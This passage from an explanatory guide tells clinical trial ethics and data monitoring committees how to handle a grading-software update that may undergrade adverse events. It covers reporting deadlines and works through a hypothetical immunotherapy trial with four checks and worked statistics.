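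HHS recommends that investigators report an unanticipated problem to the board within one week if it is a serious adverse event, and within two weeks otherwise. They can remove an immediate hazard without waiting for the board's approval, so they can switch off faulty software the same day.

If the trial is also testing the software as a medical device, the FDA requires the investigator to report certain unanticipated problems to the sponsor and the institutional review board within 10 working days. In the EU, a sponsor has seven days to report a "serious breach" of the protocol or the regulation, meaning one likely to significantly affect participants' safety or rights, or the reliability of the data. An untested software update that hid severe events could qualify as a serious breach.

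### What a data monitoring committee needs to see

FDA regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research in which participants can't give consent, according to *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), an article by the law firm Hall Render. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is draft guidance that will replace guidance from 2006 once it is final.

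Many dose-escalation trials therefore have no such committee, although their decisions depend heavily on individual grades. For these trials, the ethics committee should ask who will look for software errors in its place. The HHS guidance suggests that a monitoring plan specify what data to collect, who reviews them, how often, and what findings require action. *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, an article by the research-training provider CITI Program, reports that the NIH has proposed requiring a risk-based plan for all the clinical research it supports, including studies that are not trials. The proposal is open for comment until January 6, 2027.

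If a trial does have a data monitoring committee, its usual safety tables may not mention the software at all. The committee should ask for four additions:

- the date of every change to the software or the CTCAE version
- severe events in each treatment group, before and after each change
- the number of grades that reviewers raised and lowered in each group
- hospital admissions and deaths in each group

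### A fall in severe events after an update

A hypothetical trial compares a new immunotherapy with chemotherapy, with 200 participants in each group. The supplier updated the grading software on 1 April. At its July meeting, the data monitoring committee sees these numbers of severe events.

| Period | Immunotherapy | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| January to March, old version | 36 | 18 |
| April to June, new version | 18 | 17 |

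In the spring, the committee had considered advising the sponsor to stop the trial, because severe events were twice as common on the immunotherapy as on the chemotherapy. Based on the new figures, the immunotherapy now seems about as safe as the chemotherapy. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a change this large between the two periods would occur only about 2% of the time if the true rate had stayed the same and the events were independent.

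An update can affect just one group even though the software processes notes from both. In this trial, the immunotherapy mainly causes colitis, which a language model grades from clinic notes. The chemotherapy mainly causes low blood counts, which fixed rules grade from laboratory results. If the new model undergrades colitis, the number of recorded severe events will drop almost entirely in the immunotherapy group.

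The fall could also reflect a real improvement. Doctors might have learned to treat colitis earlier, or the participants most prone to it might have stopped treatment by April. The committee should ask for four checks before giving any advice based on the fall.

1. **Compare dates.** A grading change follows the date on which the software processed a note, while a real change follows the date on which the event began. If colitis that began in late March gets lower grades when the software processes the notes in April, the update is the likelier cause. If the fall began in early March, the update can't explain all of it.
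2. **Run both versions on the same notes.** If the old version finds 35 severe events in the notes from April to June and the new one finds 18, the versions grade differently. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, staff can run the new one on the notes from January to March instead.
3. **Compare hospital admissions and deaths.** These do not depend directly on the software's grade. Delayed doses are less useful, because investigators may delay fewer doses when the software proposes lower grades.
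4. **Regrade a blinded sample.** Clinicians grade events from both periods and both groups without seeing the treatment, the date or the software's grade. The sample should include events that the software graded as mild or moderate, and some notes in which it found nothing.

The table shows the results that the committee might expect in the immunotherapy group under each explanation.

| Measure | January to March | April to June, if the update caused the fall | April to June, if the fall is real |
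|---|---|---|---|
| Severe events, software in use at the time | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Severe events, old version | 36 | 35 | 18 |
| Severe events, blinded clinicians | 38 | 37 | 19 |
| Hospital admissions for adverse events | 14 | 14 | 7 |

No single check is conclusive. Admissions could fall from 14 to 7, or rise from 7 to 14, by chance about 19% of the time, and there are usually even fewer deaths. The second check shows only that the two versions disagree. The old version might have been overgrading colitis, so the clinicians' grades are needed to determine which version is right.

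The blinded sample also has to be large enough. Suppose the new version gave grade 2 to 120 events in the immunotherapy group, and clinicians regrade 40 of them and find six severe. This suggests that 18 of the 120 were severe, enough to explain the whole fall. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 36, so part of the fall could still be real. Regrading all 120 would take about 20 hours at ten minutes each, which is worth spending to avoid a wrong decision about the trial. The clinicians should regrade events from January to March in the same way, because they might generally give higher grades than either version.

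The committee should request these checks for both groups and both periods. If it asks the sponsor to regrade only the immunotherapy group, the sponsor will learn that something has changed there, which could influence how it runs the trial. A statistician independent of the sponsor's trial team should handle the results by group.

During the checks, the committee should treat the higher rate from January to March as current and keep any precautions it advised because of that rate. It should also ask for manual grading of possible severe events. If admissions or deaths are rising, it can advise the sponsor to pause enrolment without waiting for the regrading.

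If the update caused the fall, the committee should judge the drug on the clinicians' grades, which still show about twice as many severe events on the immunotherapy. The investigators need to know at once about any participants whose severe colitis the software undergraded. If the fall is real, the committee needs to know what caused it. Earlier treatment of colitis would make the drug safer for future participants too. But if the people most prone to colitis had stopped taking the drug by April, anyone who enrols now would face the same risk as the first participants.
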